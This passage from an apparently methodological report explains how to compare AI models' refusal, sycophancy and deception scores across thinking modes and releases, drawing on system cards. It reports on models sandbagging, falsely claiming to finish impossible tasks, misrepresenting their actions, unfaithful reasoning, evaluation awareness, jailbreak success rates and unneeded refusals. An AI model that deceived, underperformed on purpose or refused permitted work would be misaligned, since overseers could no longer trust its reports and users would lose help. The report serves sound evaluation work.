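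The size of the gap also depends heavily on the grader. On SORRY-Bench, graded by its own judge, the 8B model complied with 37.1% of requests in standard mode and 58.6% in thinking mode, a gap of 21.5 points. With a third grader, Llama Guard 2, the unsafe rate on AILuminate rose from 3.6% to 9.1%. Differences between the prompt sets can't easily explain such a wide range. One possible reason is that SORRY-Bench's judge also read the reasoning, as it did for many of the reworded requests in the same paper. The gap is in the same direction with all three graders, but an analyst shouldn't apply a gap measured with one grader to a trend measured with another.

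The gap between modes also depends on how the prompts are worded. When Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, the 8B model complied with requests in the most effective style 92.6% of the time in standard mode and 98.0% in thinking mode. The gap fell to 5.4 points because both rates were close to the maximum.

*SafeRBench* (2025) also tested Qwen3 in both modes, with partly different results. Thinking increased risk in the 0.6B model, reduced it in mid-sized models and increased it again in the 235B model. If the mid-sized group includes the 4B and 8B models, the two studies found opposite effects for those models. Their measures differ somewhat because *SafeRBench* also scored how serious a harmful answer was and how easily someone could act on it.

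Anthropic's results for its own models look different. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 gave slightly safer answers to harmful requests with thinking on, by 0.8 and 0.6 points. Anthropic also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's final answers broke Anthropic's policies about equally often in both modes, and that the model's reasoning broke them less often than its answers did. Latif and colleagues also found that Qwen3's reasoning was unsafe less often than its answers.

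Thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more cautious about harmless requests. The 45% reduction in unneeded refusals in standard mode matches a fall from 22.8% to 12.5% on test prompts that Anthropic kept separate from the training prompts. If the 31% reduction in thinking mode also starts from 22.8%, the thinking-mode rate is about 15.7%, which is about 3 points higher than in standard mode. Anthropic capped thinking at 8,192 tokens in this test. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 refused almost no harmless requests in either mode.

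The direction of thinking's effect on refusal differs between Qwen3 and Claude Opus, and perhaps between sizes of Qwen3, so an analyst can't assume that the gap between modes in one model family applies to another.

### Deception, false premises and trust in sources

The evidence on other behaviors is thinner. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in a joint exercise with Anthropic, usually with thinking on and sometimes also with it off. To test for scheming, such as deliberately performing badly or falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. Opus 4 did worse with thinking than without it. But OpenAI had designed most of the scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models, and it warned against drawing broad conclusions from so few artificial situations.

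In another test, users tried to talk a math tutor into giving away the answer. This appears to be the jailbreak scenario in which OpenAI reports that Claude models resisted better with thinking off. OpenAI's most specific comparison is between Sonnet 4 without thinking and Opus 4 with thinking. Because both the model and the mode change, this comparison can't measure the effect of the mode alone.

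Thinking seems to help with questions built on a false premise. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, thezvi notes that the model did very well on such questions, especially with thinking. This secondhand summary gives no figure, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

The direction varies again in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B judge the reliability of sources with and without thinking. In both modes, all four models treated a source with misleading numbers about as favorably as one with a plausible method. Thinking did change how much a source's presentation mattered. With thinking, Sonnet's and Opus's scores on the paper's SPI measure rose by 0.04 when a source described a plausible method, Qwen3's fell by 0.14 when the presentation was minimal, and Haiku's fell at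 every level of presentation. An analyst could detect the shared weakness in either mode but would need both to track its size.

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.1 compares sycophancy and evaluation awareness (a model's suspicion that it is being tested) between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but not between modes. Sycophancy looked similar in the two releases, and signs of evaluation awareness rose slightly in Opus 4.1. Evaluation awareness is harder to measure by mode than refusal is. In thinking mode, the model writes much more text in which it could mention that a situation looks like a test, so a grader who reads all of it may find more suspicion even if the model is no more suspicious. The analyst should therefore score the reasoning and the answer separately.

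### What else changes with the toggle

Switching thinking on can change the length of the final answer, and a longer answer has more room for a false statement or a harmful detail. The model may also give no answer if its reasoning uses up the token limit. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that Latif and colleagues tested, produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe, but the rate would fall to 11.7% if the missing answers counted as safe. A missing answer is not a refusal, so the analyst should report the share of prompts answered in each mode. Missing answers were hardly a problem for Qwen3, which answered at least 98% of the requests with thinking on.

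Besides the system prompt that turns thinking on in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompts may also differ in any default instructions that chat products add. Testing through the API with a fixed prompt at least avoids those instructions.

Training can also treat the modes differently. In a note added to its Claude Opus 4.5 system card in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) says it still did not train on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. A gap between modes may therefore reflect what training rewarded in each mode as well as the effect of reasoning. Reading the reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the cause. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with a clue to the answer. When the clue changed the model's answer, the model mentioned the clue in its reasoning only about 30% of the time.

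The most serious problem for trend analysis is that standard mode may still contain reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model scored 63% in thinking mode, with an average of 11,394 tokens per response, and 24% in standard mode, with an average of 4,062 tokens, which is enough for several pages of working. The paper compares these results with those of an older Qwen model that has no thinking mode, and concludes that hybrid models only partly suppress their reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) similarly describes the standard mode of released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking, and proposes a design in which each mode has some weights of its own. That might separate the modes better, but a comparison between them would no longer hold the weights constant.

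The amount of leaked reasoning can also change from one release to the next. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to hybrid models in standard mode only. Much of the improvement came from thinking-mode behavior appearing in standard mode rather than from new ways of solving problems.

The AIME24 and reinforcement learning results concern capability, so they don't show how much leakage changes refusal or sycophancy. Behavioral comparisons still face the risk that "standard mode" means something different in each release. If a developer's next model reasons more in standard mode, its standard-mode sycophancy score may move toward its thinking-mode score, which would shrink the gap between modes. An analyst who looks only at the scores could mistake this for a change in the model's underlying tendency toward sycophancy.

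Recording the average length of standard-mode responses and the share that contain step-by-step working before the answer helps detect leakage. The test prompts should also avoid phrases such as "think step by step", which can trigger reasoning in either mode. Anthropic checked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for harmful content in this kind of reasoning, which appears outside the thinking section when a prompt asks for it.

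### Why GPT-5's two main models can't provide a mode gap

A difference in scores between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking is not a mode gap, because OpenAI trained the two models separately. An analyst could still run the same prompts on both, subtract the scores prompt by prompt and calculate a valid interval for the difference.

OLMo 3 shows how much training can matter. Its Instruct and Think versions start from the same base model but go through different post-training. Latif and colleagues found that the final Think version gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct version, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. After the first stage of post-training, the gaps were 5.9 and 9.0 points. Because the two versions differed in training data and goals as well as in reasoning, they do not attribute the difference to reasoning alone. The same caution applies to the separately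 released Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3.

Comparing gpt-5-main with gpt-5-thinking still helps estimate how much a user's experience depends on which model answers. The analyst should record the result as a difference between models.

### When one value is enough

The mode gap matters only relative to the changes the trend is meant to show. Suppose a behavior typically changes by Δ between adjacent releases measured in the same mode, and the mode gap is g. An analyst who compares the old release in standard mode with the new one in thinking mode will measure Δ + g, and the opposite mix gives Δ − g. If g is a quarter of Δ, mixing the modes can make the change look at most 25% too large or too small. If g equals Δ, it can double the change or erase it, and a larger gap can reverse the change's direction.

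To decide whether one value per release is enough, an analyst can first estimate the typical change from earlier pairs of releases, all measured in the same mode, and then measure the mode gap. One value may serve if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies within a quarter of the typical change on either side of zero. Otherwise, the modes should be kept apart. The quarter is a convention, and an analyst who cares only about direction could accept a larger share, but should choose it before seeing the results.

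The rule uses the whole interval because a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. In the 400-prompt example, the interval for release C runs from −7.2 to −0.8. If releases typically differ by 10 points, the limit is 2.5 points and C needs two observations. Narrowing the interval to about ±1 point would take roughly ten times as many prompts, or fewer with several samples per prompt.

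Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are a good real test case because Anthropic published results for both models in both modes. The table shows the percentage of harmless responses to requests that violate Anthropic's usage policy, so higher is better.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode | Mode gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96.88 | 97.67 | +0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.45 | 99.06 | +0.61 |
| Change between releases | +1.57 | +1.39 | |

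The average mode gap is 0.70 points, almost half the average change of 1.48 points from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, so under the rule the modes stay separate. Comparing Opus 4 in standard mode with Opus 4.1 in thinking mode would show an improvement of 2.18 points, while comparing Opus 4 in thinking mode with Opus 4.1 in standard mode would show only 0.78. An analyst who only needs the direction of change could use one value per model, because both comparisons show an improvement.

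If the errors in the four published figures are independent, Anthropic's margins imply a gap of 0.70 ± 0.52 points and a change of 1.48 ± 0.52 points. Calculating the differences prompt by prompt would probably narrow these margins, but the card reports only averages. Anthropic's overall rates, 97.27% for Opus 4 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1, match the simple average of the two modes, so they can be compared with each other but not with a rate for Claude Opus 5.5, which has no standard mode.

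The same card shows why an analyst can't infer the effect of mode on one measure from its effect on another. On harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from 0.09% to 0.13% in standard mode and from 0.01% to 0.04% in thinking mode. The gap between modes is at least twice the change between releases, so an analyst who mixed them could report a fall from 0.09% to 0.04% or a rise from 0.01% to 0.13%. But all four rates are smaller than their margins of error, so the test shows no clear trend in either mode. The analyst would need harder harmless prompts before the choice of mode mattered.

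Opus 4.1 was also a minor update, and a single pair of releases is a poor guide to the typical change. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, unneeded refusals fell by 10.3 points in standard mode, while the estimated gap between modes was about 3 points, or a third as large. The rule still keeps the modes apart in this case, but mixing them would distort the trend less.

Analysts need to measure the gap again for each release, because training can change one mode more than the other. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* says that every model the company released from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Haiku 4.5 is a hybrid, so an analyst with access to those snapshots can check whether the gap stays stable. A stable gap may later help join a standard-mode series to a thinking-mode one. For models whose thinking can't be turned off, the analyst can run the same paired test on two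 effort settings and apply the same rule to the difference.

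## Choosing the predecessor of a new release

After deciding how many observations a release needs, an analyst has to choose a predecessor for each one. The choice affects the size of the reported change and sometimes its direction. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, the rate of false answers to short factual questions falls by 12 percentage points or rises by 1, depending on which older and newer models the analyst pairs.

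### What makes one release continue another

Six kinds of evidence can support the claim that one release continues another.

| Criterion | Where to find the evidence | How often it is public |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | System cards, launch posts, retirement notices | Often, but not for every mode |
| Shared base model | Model cards and technical reports | Seldom for closed models |
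| Similar post-training | Descriptions of training methods | Usually only in outline |
| Same mode | API documentation, test conditions | Usually, though the effort setting may be missing |
| Same place in the product range | Prices, menus, default models | Almost always |
| Same name | The release itself | Always |

A base model is what pretraining produces, before post-training shapes its behavior. If two releases share a base model, any difference between their weights comes from later training. Closed developers rarely say whether their releases share one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), however, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with extra computation in parallel. Pro is therefore a setting of GPT-5.5, not its successor.

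Indirect clues, such as the date when a model's training knowledge ends, are weak evidence of its predecessor. In *GPT-5*, the software developer Willison (2025) gives knowledge cutoffs of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5 and 30 May 2024 for the mini and nano versions. Different dates suggest different training data, but they don't show how the models are related. Two models with the same date could also have separate bases.

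Post-training matters more for most behavioral measures. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse forbidden requests outright, but it trained the GPT-5 models with safe-completions, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the company's policies. Refusals could therefore fall between o3 and gpt-5-thinking because the newer model gives safe partial answers, even if it gives no more harmful help. The change from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant looks more continuous, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the approach to safety as largely the same for both.

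Prices are easy to find but can suggest the wrong predecessor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost the same as the Sonnet models before it, but GPT-5's prices are harder to interpret. Willison reports that GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in the API, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o and $2 and $8 for o3. Its output price matches GPT-4o's, but the API version is the reasoning model, which OpenAI treats as o3's successor. A developer who used GPT-4o through the API might still have moved to GPT-5 at "minimal" effort, which turns off most of the reasoning, and never used gpt-5-main.

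Similar scores do not show that one model succeeds another. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 an ECI score of 158.67, GPT-5.6 Terra 158.86 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.06. OpenAI presents Sol as its new flagship and Terra as a lower-cost option. An analyst who chose Terra as the successor to GPT-5.5 for its similar score would find no progress, because matching on scores guarantees that result. The same mistake is possible with refusal or sycophancy scores.

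When the criteria conflict, the analyst should choose between them based on the research question. For a study of how training affects behavior, the base model and post-training should take priority. For a study of behavior under fixed conditions, the mode has to match. For a study of what users experience, the comparison should start from the model they had before. Because outsiders can't inspect the weights, the developer's statement can fill gaps. The analyst should never choose a predecessor by shared name alone. The analyst should write down the order of priority before looking at the results and, if two predecessors still seem equally good, keep both comparisons.

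### Four ways to compare GPT-5 with older models

The GPT-5 system card includes a table in which OpenAI names a predecessor for each part of the system.

| Part of GPT-5 | Predecessor |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano |

Most pairs match in both size and mode. The nano pair matches only in size, because GPT-4.1-nano has no separate reasoning stage and its successor does.

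An analyst following this table would compare GPT-4o with gpt-5-main and o3 with gpt-5-thinking. Crossing the lineages adds two comparisons, GPT-4o with gpt-5-thinking and o3 with gpt-5-main. The next table shows all four for SimpleQA without web access and for OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreak score is the share of answers that were not unsafe.

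| Measure | GPT-4o to main | o3 to thinking | GPT-4o to thinking | o3 to main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, false answers (lower is better) | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| SimpleQA, correct answers (higher is better) | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.08 |
| Jailbreaks, nonviolent crime (higher is better) | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.058 | −0.051 |
| Jailbreaks, violence | −0.007 | +0.007 | +0.044 | −0.044 |
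| Jailbreaks, abuse, disinformation and hate | −0.003 | +0.004 | +0.018 | −0.017 |
| Jailbreaks, sexual content | +0.006 | +0.004 | +0.034 | −0.024 |

The false-answer rates behind the first row are 0.52 for GPT-4o, 0.46 for o3, 0.47 for gpt-5-main and 0.40 for gpt-5-thinking. Each crossed comparison combines a change within one lineage with the difference that already existed between the old models:

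GPT-4o to thinking: (0.40 − 0.46) + (0.46 − 0.52) = −0.06 − 0.06 = −0.12

o3 to main: (0.47 − 0.52) + (0.52 − 0.46) = −0.05 + 0.06 = +0.01

The direction reverses when the old difference is larger than the new model's improvement on its own predecessor, and here it is only slightly larger. The published rates have two decimal places, so the true increase could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02, and the safest reading is "no clear change". The 8-point drop in correct answers is much harder to dismiss.

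The choice of predecessor matters even more for the card's jailbreak results, which can support a claim of stability, serious decline or large improvement. Within each lineage the results barely change, and OpenAI describes them as roughly on par. But on prompts about nonviolent crime, the rate of unsafe answers rises from 1.5% to 6.6% between o3 and gpt-5-main, and falls from 6.3% to 0.5% between GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking.

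The crossed comparisons describe a real change for some users, such as someone who had used o3 for every question and whose questions then went to gpt-5-main. How often this happened affects any average for the product, which the section on routing covers. For a study of training, the comparisons within each lineage are better because they come closer to holding the mode constant.

Following OpenAI's table also helps show what improved on SimpleQA. The correct and false shares add up to 1.00 for o3, which means it answered practically every question, and to 0.95 for gpt-5-thinking. Of the 6-point fall in false answers, about 5 points come from questions left unanswered and 1 point from extra correct answers. The shift toward leaving questions unanswered is much larger in the mini lineage. From o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, the false share falls from 0.75 to 0.26 and the correct share from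 0.24 to 0.22, while the unanswered share rises from about 1% to 52%. An honesty series built on the mini models would show a fall in false answers about eight times as large as one built on the full reasoning models.

For deception, the card reports on only one of the lineages. OpenAI defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, and gives these results:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
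|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't overcome, deception rate | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Browsing with broken tools, deception rate | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Questions about a missing image, deception rate | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| AbstentionBench, share of unanswerable questions recognized | 0.44 | 0.53 |

These results don't include GPT-4o or gpt-5-main, so they can't show that "GPT-5" as a whole became less deceptive. OpenAI also used a monitor to look for deception in conversations resembling real use, and it flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning, so analysts can't use this measure for a model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

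OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure when tools were broken, images were missing or coding tasks were impossible. The tests with the largest improvements closely resemble that training. The improvement on AbstentionBench, an external test, was only 9 points. An analyst can fairly credit the new training with reducing deception in situations like those it covered, but the results may overstate the change elsewhere.

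### Following the Instant and Thinking lines

OpenAI later sold its fast models as "Instant" and its reasoning models as "Thinking", and neither line uses every version number. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline because no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists. An analyst who simply subtracted 0.1 from the version number would have chosen a fast model, GPT-5.3 Instant, or a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Two months later, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) named GPT-5.3 Instant as the main baseline because there was no GPT-5.4 Instant.

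GPT-5.3-Codex has some claim to be a second predecessor of GPT-5.4. A copy of OpenAI's release notes, *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring*, describes GPT-5.4 as incorporating the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the GPT-5.4 card says that its safeguards against cyber misuse build on those for Codex. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 scores 3.18 points above GPT-5.2 but only 0.27 above GPT-5.3-Codex. The sizes of these capability gaps don't carry over to behavior, but having two predecessors still matters when choosing behavioral comparisons. GPT-5.2 Thinking is the natural comparison for sycophancy in conversation, while a test of whether the model asks permission before changing code should also include GPT-5.3-Codex.

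The Instant line shows why an analyst should look further back than the latest predecessor. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports the share of answers that stay within policy on difficult prompts, along with the values for three earlier Instant models.

| Model | Self-harm | Gore | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.932 | 0.924 |
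| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.936 | 0.766 | 0.940 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.884 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.845 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.878 | 0.703 | 0.806 | 0.810 |

OpenAI tested each change from GPT-5.3 Instant for statistical significance, using the prompts on which the two models' results differed. Of the four categories, gore and sexual content declined significantly. The drop of 0.035 for sexual content involving minors was not significant, but that score had fallen with every release since GPT-5.1 Instant, by 0.114 in total, and the card has no test of the total decline. A slow decline can go unnoticed if each model is compared only with its predecessor, so the analyst should also test the change since the start of the series.

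Both values in a comparison should come from the same card. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. For example, the gore score of GPT-5.5 Instant is 0.703 in the card from May 2026 and 0.604 in a card from August, while its hate score is 0.827 in May and 1.000 in August.

An analyst tracking a standard-mode series should also check what "Instant" means. GPT-5.5 Instant runs at low reasoning effort in ChatGPT but can run at much higher effort, where it closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI still treats GPT-5.3 Instant as its predecessor because the two have the same role in ChatGPT, but this doesn't prove that they answer in the same mode.

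### When the lines meet under one name

In August 2026, the Instant and Thinking lines merged. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the updated Sol now gives Plus and Pro subscribers both instant answers and longer reasoned ones, with a slider to set the effort. Free users received GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol and Luna both replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which therefore has two successors.

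The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also referred to two different models at once, because ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex kept the July versions of Sol and Luna. OpenAI distinguishes them by month in the August card, and an analyst should do the same.

OpenAI had already updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June, so the analyst must also decide which version to treat as Sol's predecessor. The scores below are again the share of answers that stayed within policy. The self-harm test uses long conversations with a simulated user.

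| Category | 5.5 Instant at launch | 5.5 Instant, June | 5.6 Sol, August | Change from launch | Change from June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 | +0.062 | −0.066 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.827 | 0.765 | +0.161 | −0.062 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.970 | 0.914 | +0.078 | −0.056 |

In all three categories, Sol is better than the launch version but worse than the June version. A series that records every update should compare Sol with the June version, because that is the one it replaced. OpenAI also made this comparison and reported the decline on self-harm as statistically significant, though it saw no increase in bad responses in its tests with real users. If the series has one value per named release and always uses the launch version, it should record the increase, but a reader could easily mistake this for an improvement over what people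 were using in July.

OpenAI ran its safety tests of the August model at the lowest effort available in ChatGPT, to match most use, and reserved maximum effort for capability tests. The safety scores therefore continue only the Instant line. An analyst can connect the Thinking line to the August model but has no matching safety score to plot there.

On 23 November 2026 OpenAI began offering its newest release, GPT-6.2, in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). It builds on GPT-6.2 Sol, released six days earlier, but OpenAI tuned it for everyday conversation. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports that the models in Work and Codex did not change. In OpenAI's internal tests, compliance with safety policy in difficult conversations with minors rose from 77–80% to 91–94%.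 The other comparisons in both reports use GPT-6 as the baseline, not GPT-6.1 Sol, which developers can get through the API.

Retirement dates suggest a different predecessor than release order does. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) names GPT-6.2 as the replacement. OpenAI says it generally retires models two generations back. Someone who uses GPT-5.6 until it is removed and then moves to GPT-6.2 will skip GPT-6. Similarly, when OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, ChatGPT moved existing GPT-5.1 Instant conversations straight to GPT-5.3 Instant. These skips matter when studying what users experience, but a series in release order should still put GPT-6 before GPT-6.2.

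### How far to trust the developer's choice

The best argument for adopting a developer's mapping is that the developer knows how it built the models. The mapping is public from the day of release, so an analyst who commits to it can't search for the predecessor that gives the most striking result. Analysts who adopt it will also produce comparable series.

OpenAI's record gives some support to this view. OpenAI's table does not compare GPT-4o with gpt-5-thinking, although that pairing would have doubled the reported fall in false answers and shown clear gains on jailbreaks instead of flat results. OpenAI has also published results in which a new model scored worse than its baseline, including GPT-5.5 Instant on gore and GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm.

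The objection is that a developer can choose a flattering baseline, or use a fair one only when convenient. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI departs from its own mapping in two places. First, it compares gpt-5-thinking's sycophancy score of 0.040 with GPT-4o's 0.145 and gives no score for o3. If o3 scored below 0.040, sycophancy rose in the reasoning lineage. Second, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate content. OpenAI adds that o4-mini performs similarly, with a score of 0.724, but its table lists o4-mini as the predecessor of a different model.

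The health results in the August 2026 card compare GPT-5.6 Sol with "GPT-5.5 Instant" and have no column for the June update. Sol's gain of 15.6 points on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical usefulness and safety, may therefore include improvements that users already had in June.

These examples show that a developer's general mapping deserves more trust than the baseline the developer picks for a particular result. They don't show an intent to mislead, since GPT-4o was an obvious reference point after its sycophancy had caused a public problem. The analyst should apply the mapping to every measure and leave a gap where the predecessor has no score. The sycophancy series for the reasoning lineage then starts at 0.040, with no change from the predecessor to report.

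Some published results can't be converted to another baseline. OpenAI says that on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, gpt-5-main's factual error rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's and gpt-5-thinking's was 65% lower than o3's. Without the underlying rates, an analyst can't use these figures to compare gpt-5-main with o3. Blind preference tests have the same limitation. Expert testers judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 in 65.1% of comparisons about planning violent attacks, but this doesn't show how they would have rated it against GPT-4o. Analysts should record actual rates wherever developers publish them.

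### Does Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode have a predecessor?

Anthropic calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet in standard mode an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mode, price and name all support treating Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its predecessor. Anthropic names no predecessor for thinking mode, and its earlier models had no such mode.

The shared name still leaves two candidates, because Anthropic released one Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and another in October. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ECI capability score is 141.80, which is 11.80 points above the June version (130.00) and 7.51 points above the October version (134.29). Neither gain measures the upgrade in standard mode alone, because Epoch AI classes the whole release as a reasoning model. The October version is the immediate predecessor, and Anthropic used it for the refusal comparison in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card.

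An analyst can compare thinking mode with that model, but the result mixes two effects. For unneeded refusals, the estimated fall of 7.1 points breaks down like this:

−7.1 points = −10.3 (upgrade in standard mode) + 3.2 (mode gap)

Training the new model and switching to thinking have opposite effects here. Reporting the 7.1 points as the improvement in thinking mode would wrongly suggest that an earlier thinking mode existed and refused more often.

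An analyst could construct a substitute by telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write out its reasoning before answering. But prompted reasoning differs from a trained thinking mode, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also produce prompted reasoning in standard mode. In Anthropic's coding tests without extended thinking, it had a "planning" tool for writing down its thoughts. The substitute could help show how much written reasoning alone changes refusals, but it doesn't belong in the series as if it were a release.

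OpenAI's o1 was already available as a reasoning model, but it came from a different company and was trained separately, so it can appear on the same chart as a reference, not as a predecessor. The most defensible choice is to start a new series with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and continue it with Claude Sonnet 4, both in thinking mode. This makes the series shorter, but its next change will be between two models from the same company measured in the same mode.

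### Splits and merges in open models

Two Chinese developers appear to have made opposite design changes in the summer of 2025. By the usual account, DeepSeek developed its reasoning model R1 from the base of its general model V3, then combined the two lines in a hybrid, DeepSeek-V3.1. Alibaba reportedly dropped the hybrid design of Qwen3 because training the two modes separately produced better models. An analyst should check both accounts against the developers' model cards, since capability scores can't show which weights a developer reused or why it changed its design.

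The values that Epoch AI publishes fit both accounts without proving either.

| Release | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 137.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 141.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 144.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 139.64 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | July 2025 | 139.03 |
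| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.77 |

The R1 name disappears from the table after May 2025, which is consistent with a merge but also with DeepSeek abandoning the line. The table has no row for V3.1. An analyst who continues both lines to the next entry, V3.2-Exp, gets a gain of 7.91 points from V3 and 3.02 from R1.

For Qwen3, the Thinking version gained 5.13 points over the April model, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. The Instruct version lost 0.61 points, far less than the uncertainty in either value. That loss may not be a decline, because the April model was a hybrid, and under Epoch's best-score rule its value could have come largely from thinking mode, which the Instruct version doesn't have. The fair comparison for the Instruct version is with the April model in standard mode.

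These are again capability results, so the sizes are not evidence about refusal or sycophancy. Modes still need to be matched in a behavioral series, so the analyst should run the April model once in each mode, then connect its standard mode to Instruct and its thinking mode to Thinking. The April model's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can do this.

### Drawing the lineage as a graph

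Most of the cases above fit a graph but not a line, because a line allows each release at most one predecessor and one successor. Each point in the graph is a snapshot in a particular mode, and each arrow runs from a predecessor to a successor. A merge is a point with two or more incoming arrows, and a split is a point with two or more outgoing arrows. Any path along the arrows is a possible behavioral series.

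The graph can be as simple as a list of arrows with a note on what each one holds constant.

| From | To | Reason for the arrow | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | OpenAI's mapping | Safety training method |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | OpenAI's mapping | Safety training method |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI's baseline | Coding abilities from GPT-5.3-Codex |
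| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Coding abilities carried over | Role in the product range |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Replacement for paying users | One model now covers fast and reasoned answers |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | Replacement for free users | Size of the model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Updated version under the same name | Tuning for conversation |
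| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | Anthropic's description | Refusal training |
| Qwen3-235B, April, standard | Qwen3-235B Instruct, July | Same mode and family | Separate model for each mode |
| Qwen3-235B, April, thinking | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July | Same mode and family | Separate model for each mode |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode would appear as a point with no incoming arrow. DeepSeek-V3.1 can have a point even if the analyst has no score for it. That point keeps the proposed merge visible and shows that any change from V3 or R1 to V3.2-Exp spans more than one release.

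An arrow between releases in different modes needs a clear mark. In the invented example, agreement with false claims falls by 2 points from release C in standard mode (26%) to release D (24%). That fall is the sum of C's mode gap of −4 points and a rise of 2 points in thinking mode, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the change of mode. An analyst who wants to continue the standard-mode series to D can draw a dashed arrow and report the mode gap and the change in thinking mode separately.

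At a merge, the analyst should report one change for each predecessor. Averaging the changes would require choosing a weight for each line, and a simple average gives them equal weight. Release D is still one observation, even if both series end with its 24%.

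## Handling products that route between models

People who use ChatGPT get an answer from whichever model the product assigns to their request. Over many requests, what they experience is an average of the models' behavior. The average has to include every component that answers requests, even the small models that take over at usage limits. If component k answers a share wₖ of the requests and shows the behavior in a fraction rₖ of its answers, the product's rate is:

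P = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

On SimpleQA, GPT-5's fast model has a false-answer rate of 47% and its reasoning model has a rate of 40%. A product that sent 93% of the questions to the fast model and 7% to the reasoning model would have a rate of 0.93 × 0.47 + 0.07 × 0.40 = 0.465. If the reasoning model's share rose to 24%, the product's rate would fall to 0.453, even though neither model had changed.

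### How the average moves while the models stay the same

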